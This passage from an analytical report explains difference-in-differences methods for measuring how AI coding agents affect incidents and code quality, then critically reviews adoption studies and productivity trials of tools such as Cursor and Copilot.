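The newer estimators never use a team that already has an agent as a control. To see how they work, add a third team that never adopts and has 6 incidents in every period. The imputation estimator of Borusyak and colleagues then takes four steps:

1. Fit the team and period intercepts using only the team-periods without an agent. These are the early team's first period, the late team's first two and all three of the third team's.
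2. Use the intercepts to predict what each exposed team would have had without an agent. The prediction is 10 incidents in all three cases.
3. Subtract the predictions from the actual counts. This gives +1 and +3 for the early team and +1 for the late team, which are the true effects.
4. Average these effects with weights chosen in advance. Equal weights give about +1.7.

The old regression returns +1 on the same data. None of its weights is negative now, but the weight on the +3 is zero.

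Without the third team, every team would have an agent in period 3, and there would be no unexposed observation from which to estimate that period's shared change, as *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) points out. The method could then recover only the +1 in period 2. Likewise, a company that gives its last team an agent in December can't use this method to estimate any effect from December onwards.

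*Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (Callaway and Sant'Anna, 2018) instead builds the estimate from many small comparisons. It groups teams by adoption date. For each group and each later period, it takes the change in the outcome since the last period before adoption and subtracts the change among teams that never adopt. The early team's effect in period 3 is (13 − 10) − (6 − 6) = +3. If every team eventually adopts, teams that have not yet adopted can serve as controls. An analyst can also give more weight to controls that resemble the adopters, and can average the results by time since adoption, by adoption date or by calendar month.

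The third approach keeps the regression but lets the effect differ for every combination of adoption date and time since adoption. *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Abraham and Sun, 2018) then averages the effects at each time since adoption, weighting each adoption date by its share of the units. In data on 2,813 patients from a survey of older Americans, the old regression estimated that hospitalization reduced out-of-pocket medical spending, while the new method estimated an increase. Without control variables, this approach gives the same answer as one version of Callaway and Sant'Anna's.

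In practice, these methods differ mainly in how much history they use. Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator measures every change from a single baseline period, whereas the imputation estimator uses all the periods before adoption, which makes it more precise. In Hull's comparisons, standard errors were on average 40% larger than the old regression's for estimators that use a single baseline period, and 9% larger for imputation. This difference matters for monthly incident counts because they are noisy.

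The choice of method can also affect the conclusion of a study of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimated how adopting AI tools changed the number of pull requests that developers at one company opened. The regression with month intercepts gave an increase of 22%, imputation gave 14%, and Callaway and Sant'Anna's method gave 18%, which was not statistically significant. The regression gave the highest estimate here, whereas in the three-period example a growing effect made its estimate too low.

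He and colleagues suggest that the newer estimators attribute a rise in early 2026 to calendar time when AI partly caused it. That doesn't fully explain the difference, because this version of the regression also had month intercepts. Another possible reason is that the regression counted any month without recorded AI use as unexposed, even after a developer had adopted AI. A developer on leave for most of a month would use no AI and open few pull requests, which would make AI seem to increase output more than it does.

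### Reading an event-study plot

An event-study plot shows the estimated gap between adopters and controls for each month before and after adoption, usually with the last month before adoption set to zero. If the gap stays near zero before adoption and jumps afterwards, the agent is a plausible cause. If it climbs steadily through the whole plot, the two groups were probably diverging for reasons other than the agent.

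When teams adopt at different times, the old regression can mix effects from one month into the estimate for another. Abraham and Sun show that this can produce an apparent trend before adoption where none exists.

The newer software has its own trap. Roth (2024), in *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods*, simulated data in which the treatment had no effect and the treated group simply drifted upwards at a constant rate. All treated units started at the same time, so the old regression was reliable and drew a straight line. The default plot for Callaway and Sant'Anna's method showed a bend at the start of treatment, and the default plot for the imputation estimator showed a sudden drop. With a drift of half an incident a month and 16 months of earlier data, the expected values are as follows, where month 0 is the first with an agent:

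| Months since adoption | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old regression | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna, default | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Imputation, default | 6.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 4.25 | 4.75 | 5.25 |

The second row bends because the software compares each month before adoption with the previous month, but compares all later months with the last month before adoption. Setting the base period to "universal" in the R package makes the two halves comparable. The third row drops because the software compares the months before adoption with the first month, and later months with the average of all the months before adoption. For imputation, Roth suggests plotting the estimates for the months before adoption separately.

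The table also shows that using a long history can make the estimate less accurate. The agent has no effect, but the imputation estimate for its first month is 4.25 incidents, compared with 0.5 for Callaway and Sant'Anna's method. The extra precision helps only if the trends were parallel for all 16 months.

The set of teams also changes across the plot. Only teams that adopted at least a year before the data end can contribute to month 12, so a rise at the right-hand edge may just mean that early adopters were different. Restricting the plot to teams with data for every month removes this problem.

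### Why passing a trend test proves little

Researchers often test whether the estimates before adoption differ significantly from zero, and if they don't, treat that as support for parallel trends. *Pre-test with Caution* examined this practice using the plots of 12 published economics papers. For each paper, Roth calculated a steady drift from parallel trends that the test would miss half the time, and how much it would distort the results. In the worst case, the bias was larger than the paper's estimated effect, and a 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 24% of the time.

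The reason is clearest when adoption has no true effect and there are two equally precise estimates, one from before adoption and one from after. A steady drift pushes both away from zero by the same amount. If the test has a 50% chance of detecting the drift before adoption, the estimate after adoption also has a 50% chance of being significant, which is ten times the 5% error rate implied by a 95% interval.

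Reporting only the studies that pass a pre-trend test can make the bias worse. For example, adopters' incidents may be drifting upwards but happen to be low in the last month before adoption. Because the plot measures all other months against that one, the earlier drift looks flatter, which makes the study more likely to pass, and the later rise looks steeper. In simulations reported in *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026), a drift of 0.1 standard deviations per period produced a false effect in 72% of all runs and in 25% of the runs that passed the test, which is still five times the nominal rate.

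Most companies have far less data than these simulations, some of which used 1,000 units. With 20 adopting teams and 20 controls that average four incidents a month each, and only Poisson variation, each monthly estimate has a margin of error of about 1.8 incidents. If the gap between the groups grew by 0.1 incidents each month, the trend would be almost invisible in the plot, yet over the first year with agents it would add an average of 0.65 incidents a month, or 16% of the normal level. Fitting one slope to the 12 months before adoption is a better test, but it would detect that trend only 47% of the time. The test is still worth running, because a steep trend in the gap before adoption is a good reason to distrust the comparison.

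An analyst can ask how far from parallel the trends would have to be to overturn the result, instead of asking whether they were parallel. Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, developed two main ways to do this, both available in the HonestDiD software package. One assumes that, after adoption, the groups drift apart in any month by at most some multiple of the largest monthly drift seen before adoption.

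Suppose the estimated effect is +1.0 incidents in both the first and the third month, and the largest earlier drift was 0.4. If drift is no worse than before (a multiple of 1), and ignoring sampling error, the true effect in the first month is between 0.6 and 1.4. Drift can accumulate, so by the third month the range is −0.2 to 2.2, which includes zero. The first-month range excludes zero as long as the multiple is below 2.5.

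The other bound suits a drift that changes gradually. It limits how much the slope can change from one month to the next. If δ(t) is the difference in trends, then

|(δ(t+1) − δ(t)) − (δ(t) − δ(t−1))| ≤ M,

as moderndid's *Honest DiD Sensitivity Analysis* writes it. Setting M to 0 assumes that the earlier slope simply continues. With an earlier slope of 0.1 and M at 0.05, the third-month effect of +1.0 becomes a range from 0.4 to 1.0.

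Both bounds are reliable only to the extent that the past is a guide to the future. If a company reorganised a team on the day the team received its agent, data from the earlier months would not show how much the reorganisation mattered.

### Months without incidents

Economists often take the logarithm of an outcome so that they can interpret effects as percentage changes. This is awkward for incident counts because many services have no incidents in most months, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

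Dropping months with no incidents excludes the successes from the estimate. Suppose a service's monthly incidents follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.5, so 61% of months have none. If an agent halves that rate, the average among months with at least one incident falls only from 1.27 to 1.13. An analyst who dropped the other months would estimate an 11% improvement instead of 50%.

The common workaround for zero counts is to use log(1 + count), but changes in this value no longer measure percentage changes. If one team goes from 2 incidents to 3 and another from 20 to 30, both increase by 50%, but the transformed counts rise by 0.29 and 0.39. If only the smaller team had adopted an agent, the agent would appear to have cut incidents by about 10%.

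The problem is worse for failed-request minutes, because the answer then depends on the unit of time. If no service had any failures before, and agents cause a 30-minute outage in one service out of ten and have no effect on the rest, the average of log(1 + outage) rises by an amount that translates to 4% when outages are measured in hours, 41% in minutes and 112% in seconds. None of these figures is right, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

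A Poisson model avoids both problems by taking the logarithm of the expected count rather than of each observed count:

expected incidents = exp(α(i) + β(t) + τ × D(i,t)).

Months with zero incidents stay in the data, and exp(τ) is the ratio of incidents with the agent to incidents without it. The formula for the average count has to be right, but the counts don't have to follow a Poisson distribution. The standard errors should allow for correlation between months from the same team. The model also works for failed-request minutes, whatever the unit.

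A Poisson regression with team and month intercepts doesn't solve the problem of staggered adoption, because it can also use exposed teams as controls. The same imputation steps still apply. The analyst fits the model to unexposed team-months, predicts incidents for the rest, and divides the actual total by the predicted total. If a team had no incidents before adoption, the model predicts exactly zero for it afterward, so every later incident is attributed to the agent. Pooling small services before fitting the model makes this less likely.

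### Parallel in counts or in ratios

The Poisson model also assumes that, without agents, incidents in both groups would have grown by the same percentage rather than by the same number. For the payments and search teams, this change in assumption reverses the result.

| Assumption | Payments without the agent | Actual | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same change in counts (+4) | 24 | 26 | +2 incidents |
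| Same ratio (14/10 = 1.4) | 28 | 26 | −2 incidents, or −7% |

Both calculations are correct and use the same four numbers. If teams start at different levels and incidents are rising or falling, the teams' trends can't be parallel in both counts and ratios. This problem is likely with AI tools because adopters often differ from other people before they adopt. At the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters were opening far more pull requests than their coworkers before they had used any AI.

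The right scale depends on why incidents are changing. Counts are better if a shared cloud provider has four more outages and each one hits every service, while ratios are better if traffic grows by 40% everywhere and failures grow with it. Earlier data can help to decide. If payments had gone from 16 to 20 incidents in the previous quarter and search from 8 to 10, both would have grown by 25%, which favours ratios. But a count of 20 typically varies by four or five by chance, so this check needs data from many teams over several quarters.

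Controls that start at about the same level as the adopters are safer. If the control for payments had gone from 20 to 28, both methods would have given −2. When no such controls exist, the analyst should choose the scale before seeing the results and report the other one as well. If the two scales give opposite signs, the data don't show whether the agent helped.

Dividing incidents by traffic can also make teams more comparable, as long as the agent doesn't affect traffic. Dividing by deployments is a mistake here because agents change how often teams deploy.

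### What else changes when a team adopts

Teams rarely adopt an agent on an arbitrary date. A fast-growing team may adopt one to keep up with the work, and its growth would have brought more incidents anyway. To check for this, the analyst can run the same comparison with traffic or headcount as the outcome. An agent can hardly increase a service's traffic in its first month, so an apparent effect on traffic that early means the adopters were already on a different trend from the comparison teams.

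A crisis just before adoption biases the result in the other direction. Suppose a team normally has five incidents a month, has nine in May, adopts an agent in June and returns to five. If the controls didn't change, Callaway and Sant'Anna's method uses May as the baseline and estimates that the agent prevented four incidents. Imputation from the 12 months before adoption uses a baseline of 5.3 and gives an estimate of only 0.3. Researchers can check for this bias by ending the baseline three months before adoption and seeing whether the benefit remains.

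Comparing the two estimators helps distinguish a spike just before adoption from a long drift, because each distorts a different estimator more. Neither problem would arise if the company assigned adoption dates at random.

Hidden use of AI among the control teams usually makes the effect look smaller. If agents add two incidents a quarter, and 40% of the control teams start using them at the same time as the adopters, the estimate falls to 1.2. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2026) dated open-source projects' adoption of the coding tool Cursor by when Cursor's configuration file first appeared. Their controls had no such file but could have used other AI tools, so they describe their estimate as the gain from Cursor over the usual practice of the time, rather than over working without AI.

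A company can check invoices, network logs and commit messages for AI use in its control teams, and survey their members anonymously. If every team uses AI, it can compare teams that increased their use with teams that started from the same level and stayed there. *Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects* (2020) stresses matching on that starting level.

Reorganisations can distort the estimate when they happen at the same time as adoption. If a team gets a new manager, a new on-call rota and an agent in the same month, the estimated effect of the agent would include the effects of the other two changes. The analyst needs a dated list of such changes, compiled by someone who hasn't seen the incident data. A simple check is to repeat the analysis without the teams that had one of these changes within three months of adoption. If enough teams went through the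 same reorganisation without getting an agent, they make better controls than teams that weren't reorganised.

A change that reaches every team at once is less of a problem, because the month intercepts absorb it if it affects all teams equally. But they also absorb any effect of AI that reaches everyone at once. At the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, 82% of pull requests received an automated review after June 2025, whether or not their authors were using AI that month. The estimated effect of adoption therefore leaves out any effect that automated review had across the whole company.

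Finally, the agent changes over time. A team that adopted in January may be using a much better model by June, under the same product name. A change in the agent's effect can then look like learning by the team when it may come from the upgrade. Callaway and Sant'Anna's separate estimates for each adoption date help distinguish the two explanations. In June, the January and May adopters have the same model but different amounts of experience. Comparing the two groups in their second month of use instead holds experience fixed while the model differs. Both comparisons are imperfect because early and late adopters are different teams, but a sudden shift in all groups in the month of a model release would suggest that the model caused the change.

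He and colleagues tested for such shifts after three model releases. They also tested a fake release in a month without a real one, where the method should find no shift. This is a good check, but it requires developers who still work without AI, and the company had only 36 of them after the third release.

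## What the adoption studies found

Four studies have estimated what changed after projects, developers or companies adopted AI coding tools, by comparing them with others that had not. Two followed open-source projects and found more static-analysis warnings and more complex code. The other two used company data and found no rise in reverts. Hao He, then a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on three of the four, so those three share methods and may share weaknesses.

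| Setting | Adopters | Controls | Start of adoption | End of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor in open source | 806 projects | 1,380 projects | First Cursor configuration file | August 2025 |
| Autonomous agents in open source | 518 projects | 679 projects | First pull request by an agent | November 2025 |
| A company with a "2×" target | 451 developers | 113 developers | First use in the tools' logs | April 2026 |
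| Companies using Cursor | 24 companies | 8 companies | Date the agent became the default | About six months later |

### Cursor in open-source projects

The Cursor study by He and colleagues covers GitHub projects with at least 10 stars that first committed a Cursor configuration file between January 2024 and March 2025. For each adopter, the researchers looked for up to three control projects in the same programming language that had no such file and had been similarly active in the months before adoption. They kept 801 adopters and 1,172 controls in the main analysis. The median adopter had three contributors and 51 stars, so most of these projects are small, and probably few run a service that customers depend on.

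The two main quality outcomes, measured monthly with a code-checking tool called SonarQube, were the total number of warnings and cognitive complexity, a score that rises when code has many branches and nested loops and so becomes harder to follow. In the month of adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as expected. The surge ended within two months, and the average increase in lines added over the whole period was 29%. Warnings rose by 30% and complexity by 42%, and both stayed higher.

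Most of the new warnings have little to do with software failure. He and colleagues sorted a sample of 195,010 warnings from the adopting projects into 20 categories. New warnings per project rose 84%, from about 132 a month to 244, with the largest increases in naming, leftover code, complexity and style. Logic errors, security, error handling, concurrency and resource management are the five categories closest to faults that users would notice. Together they rose only 13%, from 22.6 a month to 25.5, although security warnings roughly doubled, from 1.8 to 3.8. The sample is incomplete and has no control group, so it can only describe the mix of warnings.

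The headline numbers also depend heavily on the estimator. An appendix gives results from three of them, and the standard errors there imply these 95% intervals:

| Outcome | Imputation (headline) | Two-way fixed effects | Callaway and Sant'Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +29% (4 to 58) | +83% (54 to 117) | +54% (14 to 108) |
| Warnings | +30% (18 to 44) | +18% (9 to 29) | −10% (−30 to +14) |
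| Complexity | +42% (27 to 57) | +26% (15 to 38) | −4% (−23 to +20) |

He and colleagues suggest that the last column lacks statistical power, because many groups of projects that adopted in the same month have fewer than 100 members. But low power widens intervals without shifting them in a particular direction, and the first and last intervals don't overlap for either quality outcome, so the cause is probably systematic. He and colleagues also point to the control variables, which Callaway and Sant'Anna's method fixes before adoption and the other two methods update every month. Drift may also contribute, because adopting projects were on average 496 days old at adoption, against 681 for their controls, and young codebases tend to grow and collect warnings faster. Such drift inflates imputation estimates more than Callaway and Sant'Anna's. Anyone who quotes the 30% and 42% should therefore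 say which estimator produced them.

### Whether messier code slows later work

He and colleagues then tested whether the extra warnings and complexity slow a project down. Output and complexity affect each other, so a plain regression of one on the other would mix the two effects. Their model uses complexity from two and three months earlier to predict current complexity, and relates only the predicted part to the lines developers add in the following month. This works if the older values affect later output only through current complexity. A project that spends months on a large rewrite and then has little activity could violate that assumption, although the model passed the usual tests.

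More complex code was associated with less output. The coefficients are −0.72 for complexity and −0.59 for warnings, so doubling complexity cuts the next month's added lines by 39% and doubling warnings cuts them by 33%. (The paper's text gives 64.5% and 50.3%, which don't follow from its coefficients.) Cursor's estimated effects were a 42% rise in complexity, which would cut output by 22%, and a 30% rise in warnings, which would cut it by 14%. These reductions matter, but they are too small to explain why the early surge disappeared. He and colleagues think it likely that many developers tried Cursor, got frustrated and stopped using it.

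In the same set of models, which account for how warnings and codebase size evolve together, Cursor's effect on warnings is −1%, with an interval from −7% to +5%. Its effect on complexity is +9%. He et al. conclude that much of the rise in warnings comes from having more code. This is hard to reconcile with the headline estimate, which is still a 30% rise after adjusting for lines of code. That adjustment is also questionable, because Cursor increases lines of code.

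The other robustness checks partly support these findings. The increases were larger in 379 projects where the people who edited the Cursor file also made at least 80% of the commits, which suggests that actual use of Cursor matters. The increases were smaller but still present in months with ten or more commits, and they appeared in projects with and without signs of other AI tools. However, all of these checks use the imputation estimator, so they can't resolve the difference between its results and those from Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator.

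The tools studied are also old. Cursor released its agent in November 2024 and made it the default in February 2025, so many adopters began with an editor that could change several files but was not yet an agent. When He and colleagues split the projects by adoption date, the effects on quality were somewhat weaker, possibly because models had improved. The models developers use in December 2026 are several generations newer.

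### Agents in projects with and without earlier AI tools

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, applied the same method to agents that open their own pull requests, such as Codex, Devin and Claude Code. (An IDE is a code editor with built-in development tools.) Most of the projects adopted an agent between April and July 2025. The study separates projects with no trace of an AI editor from those that already had one, and compares each group with its own controls. The intervals are again calculated from the published standard errors.

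| Outcome | No AI editor (401 projects) | Earlier AI editor (117 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% (23 to 51) | +3% (−14 to +23) |
| Lines added | +77% (44 to 116) | −6% (−35 to +36) |
| Warnings | +18% (7 to 29) | +19% (−5 to +49) |
| Complexity | +35% (20 to 51) | +43% (14 to 79) |

Agarwal and colleagues interpret these results as a lasting gain in speed only for projects new to AI, and a loss of quality for all projects. The left-hand column supports this interpretation. The right-hand column provides much weaker evidence, because the rise in warnings is not statistically significant and the 117 adopters are compared with only 73 controls. Complexity among these adopters was already significantly above its expected level two months before the first agent pull request, so the agent can't have caused that increase. Agarwal and colleagues call such early deviations concerning.

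The project selection rules may also exaggerate the agents' effect on output. A project had to have at least ten agent pull requests to count as an adopter, which excludes projects that tried an agent twice and gave up. Projects in the left-hand column also had to show no sign of an AI editor at any time, including after adoption. Both rules use information from after adoption, and the first favours projects that stayed busy, which produce more code and therefore more warnings.

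Some projects may have lost less quality than others because they told the agent how to behave. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, divided the same adopters by whether they had committed AI configuration, such as a file of coding rules for the agent. Among projects with no AI editor, complexity rose 53% without such files and 27% with them, and the rise in warnings was 1.7 times as large without them. Commits rose by 28–38% either way. The files may not have caused the difference, because disciplined teams are more likely to write them and would probably have kept their code simpler anyway. In a separate sample of company repositories, teams committed 73.8% of these files once and never edited them again, which makes it less likely that the files explain the whole difference. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis.

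Another study suggests that the code itself has become only slightly more complex. In *Decoupling Code Complexity from Newcomer Participation*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) identified 1,888 projects that had committed an agent's configuration file, but only 603 had a genuine period before adoption to compare with. They measured complexity per function, so adding more functions doesn't in itself worsen a project's score. Cognitive complexity rose by about 11% in Python, compared with the earlier estimate of 42% for Cursor. A simpler measure, which counts the possible paths through a function, rose by 3–4% across all languages. The 11% is close to the 9% that He and colleagues found after accounting for codebase size, so around 10% is a more believable estimate than 42% of the added difficulty of a typical piece of code.

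### A company that set out to double its output

The study by He and colleagues of a company's "2×" mandate comes closest to answering what most firms want to know. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The company gave the researchers its AI tools' usage logs and its record of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, starting in January 2024. The estimates use the 564 developers active in at least three months.

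By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had reached 2.09 times their level in early 2025. He et al. attribute a roughly 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own adoption and growing use of AI, and can't tell how much of the rest came from AI. Pull requests rose 44% at adoption in repositories created since 2022, and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. A company's oldest code often runs the services its customers rely on most, so the average results may not apply to those services.

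The number of pull requests across the company grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share covered by AI reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%. If people had been catching many faults that AI reviewers miss, reverts and repairs should have become more common. He and colleagues found no such rise and treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they add that their measures miss defects and incidents.

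### What a flat revert rate could hide

After a developer adopted AI, the share of that developer's pull requests that were reverts fell by 0.4 percentage points, a change significant at the 10% level but not at 5%. The study reports no standard error, but that significance level implies one slightly over 0.2 points and a confidence interval from about −0.9 to +0.1. Subtracting the other types of pull request from the total suggests that reverts were roughly 3% of pull requests before the mandate. The estimate therefore looks precise enough to rule out all but a tiny increase in this share.

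This is the share of a developer's pull requests that undo an earlier change, whereas measuring faulty work requires the share that are later undone. If an AI user merges a bad change and a colleague reverts it, the study counts the revert as the colleague's. Worse code from AI users could therefore raise reverts among both adopters and non-adopters, and comparing the two groups would not reveal it. The regression also has a term for changes that affected everyone after the mandate, such as less thorough review. That term is +0.3 points and not significant even at the 10% level, so its 95% confidence interval must extend to at least +0.6 points, or nearly a fifth more reverts per pull request.

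The number of reverts can also rise a lot while the revert rate stays flat. He and colleagues estimate that, at the usage levels of April 2026, each developer's pull requests had grown by a factor of 1.8 and reverts by a factor of 1.4. This estimate doesn't adjust for calendar months. With that adjustment, the step in reverts at adoption is 6%, which is not statistically significant. Across the company, reverts must have more than doubled, because pull requests tripled and the share of reverts declined only slightly.

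Bug fixes grew faster than any other type of pull request, to 2.6 times their earlier number per developer. That would raise their share of pull requests from about 14% to 20%. AI tools write more regular titles, which makes fixes easier to identify, but He and colleagues found that this doesn't explain the whole shift. The additional fixes may repair old faults that nobody had time for before, or new faults that AI introduced. These possibilities have opposite implications for reliability, and the researchers couldn't distinguish between them without access to the company's issue tracker.

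One study checked whether the author of a merged pull request opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days. This happened after 45.5% of all pull requests, and 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-written ones. But people who submitted AI-written pull requests also opened new features more often, so they may simply have been busier. After adjusting for this, the difference was 0.3 points (p = 0.78), which implies a standard error of about 1.1 points and a 95% confidence interval from −1.8 to +2.4.

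An upper limit of 2.4 points on this outcome allows for a larger rise in faults. Because 45.5% of authors would have opened some fix within the week anyway, an additional faulty pull request changes the outcome only in the other 54.5% of cases. Faults could therefore have risen by as much as 2.4 / 0.545 = 4.4 points, assuming every author repairs every added fault in a separate, recognisable fix within a week. The rise could be larger still, because often a colleague will make the repair, or nobody will notice the fault until the next month. The table shows the largest rise that the interval allows if 5% of pull requests were faulty to begin with.

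| Share of added faults that the author fixes within a week | Largest hidden rise | Resulting fault rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.4 points | 9.4% |
| Half | 8.8 points | 13.8% |
| A quarter | 17.7 points | 22.7% |

A flat result is therefore compatible with a near doubling of the fault rate on the most favourable assumption, and with a near tripling if authors fix half of the added faults this way. It is equally compatible with a fall. The test also compares AI-written pull requests with others by the same person in the same month, so any harm that overstretched reviewers did to both kinds cancels out.

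### Companies using Cursor

In *AI Agents and Higher-Order Work* (2025), Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago used data from Cursor's platform. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* describes usage data on 86,665 developers in 1,000 organisations. The comparison of output covers only 24 organisations that had access to Cursor and eight that did not. After the agent became the default, weekly merges rose by 39% relative to the controls, and revert rates did not change significantly over the next six months. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) adds that the share of bug fixes fell, whereas it rose at the company with the mandate.

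Because the agent became the default on a single date, the organisations did not each choose when to switch it on, so a crisis or hiring spree at one of them is less likely to coincide with the change. But they did choose whether to use Cursor, and those that did may have been growing faster.

With only eight controls, "no significant change" in reverts is weak evidence. Suppose that, without agents, an organisation's revert rate typically rises or falls by 30% from one half-year to the next. The standard error of the comparison is then 30% × √(1/24 + 1/8), or about 12%, and the 95% margin is about ±25%. Even if reverts per merge rose by a fifth, the study would usually report no significant change. If the revert rate doubled at just one control, the control average would rise by an eighth and hide an equal rise among Cursor's customers.

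Cursor sells the agent, so it benefits from a result like this one, but its president, Oskar Schulz, wrote that no single metric yet captures AI's economic impact on software engineering. With 39% more merges, a steady revert rate also means 39% more reverts.

### Why warnings rise and reverts do not

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing a count with a rate. The open-source studies report the total number of warnings in a codebase, which goes up when the codebase grows. The company studies report reverts as a share of pull requests or merges, which does not. Putting both kinds of result in both forms brings them closer together:

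| Measure | Change in the count | Change in the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings, Cursor in open source | +30% | −1%, allowing for codebase size |
| Complexity, Cursor in open source | +42% | +9%, allowing for codebase size |
| Reverts, company with the mandate | +43% per developer | −20% per pull request |
| Reverts, companies using Cursor | about +39% | no significant change |

The count rises by 30–43% in every row, but only complexity clearly rises as a rate. The increases are similar partly by coincidence, because the studies adjust for different things. The simplest reading is still that AI tools led people to produce more code, with about as many warnings and reverts per unit of code. The effect on users depends on whether failures increase with the amount of change or with the amount of useful software, which none of the four studies measured.

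The outcomes also capture different problems. A badly named variable can trigger a warning but is no reason to roll back a release, and a change that overloads a database at peak traffic may trigger no warning.

Differences in setting probably matter too. A company with paid reviewers, automated tests and staged releases can stop many faults before they require a revert, while a three-person open-source project often has none of these safeguards. In the Cursor study, He and colleagues similarly expect that compulsory review and testing in companies might prevent some of the build-up they observed.

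Newer models may have helped, since the company with the mandate was using much newer ones by April 2026 than the open-source projects had in 2024. But the difference between warnings and reverts was there before those models. Sarkar studied the same product as the Cursor study, in overlapping months, and also found no significant rise in reverts.

Finally, if complexity does lead to longer outages, these studies may have been too short to show it. A revert usually comes within days of a change, but code that is 10% harder to understand may cause no trouble until two years later, when an engineer who has never seen it has to repair it during an outage. The Cursor study's follow-up focuses on six months after adoption, and the company's records cover less than a year after the surge in AI-written code.

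### No study of production incidents

No adoption study published by early December 2026 uses production incidents as its outcome. Several newer studies are large and carefully designed, but they measure other things. Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek (2026), in *Augmentation with Dilution*, followed 11,097 open-source projects and found that the number of human contributors held steady after projects began using agents, while the depth of review increased by 5.3%. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) counts signs of poor design per thousand lines of Java. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined data on the activity and AI tool use of more than 100,000 developers, but could infer quality only from app ratings and downloads.

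Faros' telemetry still comes closest to measuring incidents as an outcome. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites it as evidence that incidents per pull request have grown, but the telemetry has no control group.

The gap exists because most open-source projects, whose histories researchers can download, run no service and keep no incident log, while companies keep these logs but rarely share them. The company with the mandate gave outsiders access to its pull requests and tool logs, but not to its issue tracker or release records.

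Sample size is another obstacle. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) used simulated teams to estimate how many teams a study would need. Under idealised conditions, detecting a change of about four points in stability took around 50 teams, and testing whether the effect depends on a team's capabilities took several hundred. The 564 developers in the mandate study would make about 70 teams of eight. That would be enough to detect a change of that size if half of them had gone without AI for a while, but four in five developers had adopted it by the end of the data.

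## What productivity studies say about reliability

Researchers have studied AI's effect on developers' output much more thoroughly than its effect on failures, and some of the output studies randomly assigned thousands of people. People therefore cite these studies in arguments about reliability too, claiming either that faster work must be sloppier or that developers have sped up without visible harm. None of the main studies counted incidents, so their usefulness for judging reliability depends on what else they recorded.

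### Field experiments with early completion tools

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025; since published in *Management Science*) provides the largest randomised evidence, from experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. In 2022 and 2023, each company gave randomly chosen developers earlier access than their colleagues to GitHub Copilot, which then only suggested code as people typed. Across 4,867 developers, using Copilot raised completed pull requests by 26% (95% interval about 6% to 46%). The average effect of being offered early access was smaller, because 30–40% of the developers never tried the tool.

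At two of the companies, the researchers could also see how often developers compiled their code and whether the builds succeeded. The intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Effect of using Copilot | Microsoft | Accenture |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | +27% (2 to 53) | +18% (−19 to +55) |
| Builds | +23% (−5 to +51) | +92% (40 to 145) |
| Build success rate | −1% (−10 to +7) | −17% (−31 to −3) |

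Before the experiment, 51% of Accenture's builds succeeded. Given that rate, the estimates imply about 59% more successful builds and 2.3 times as many failed ones. Cui and colleagues suggest that developers may have accepted Copilot's suggestions and compiled the code to see whether it worked. This wouldn't necessarily harm users, because it happens before review and release.

At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10%. This is mildly reassuring, but reviewers can approve code that later fails. The number of comments per pull request rose by an estimated 23%, but the interval runs from −32% to +78%, which is too wide to tell whether reviewers found more to criticise. The third company supplied only pull request counts.

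### METR's trials and the developers who would not work without AI

METR's first trial, which DORA cites as evidence against self-reports, randomised tasks instead of people. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 developers who listed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks where AI was allowed took 19% longer, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7, so the result reflects older tools.

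The recorded time included making changes that reviewers asked for, so a fault caught in review made a task slower, but a fault that reached users had no effect on the result. Becker and colleagues state that merged pull requests in these projects rarely contain mistakes, because review is strict. That may be true, but the trial didn't test it and was too small to do so. If 5% of tasks done without AI and 10% of tasks done with it had led to a fault, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only about a third of the time.

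METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In the raw estimates that METR (2026) published in February, the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) call the data an unreliable signal and think the true speed-up was probably larger.

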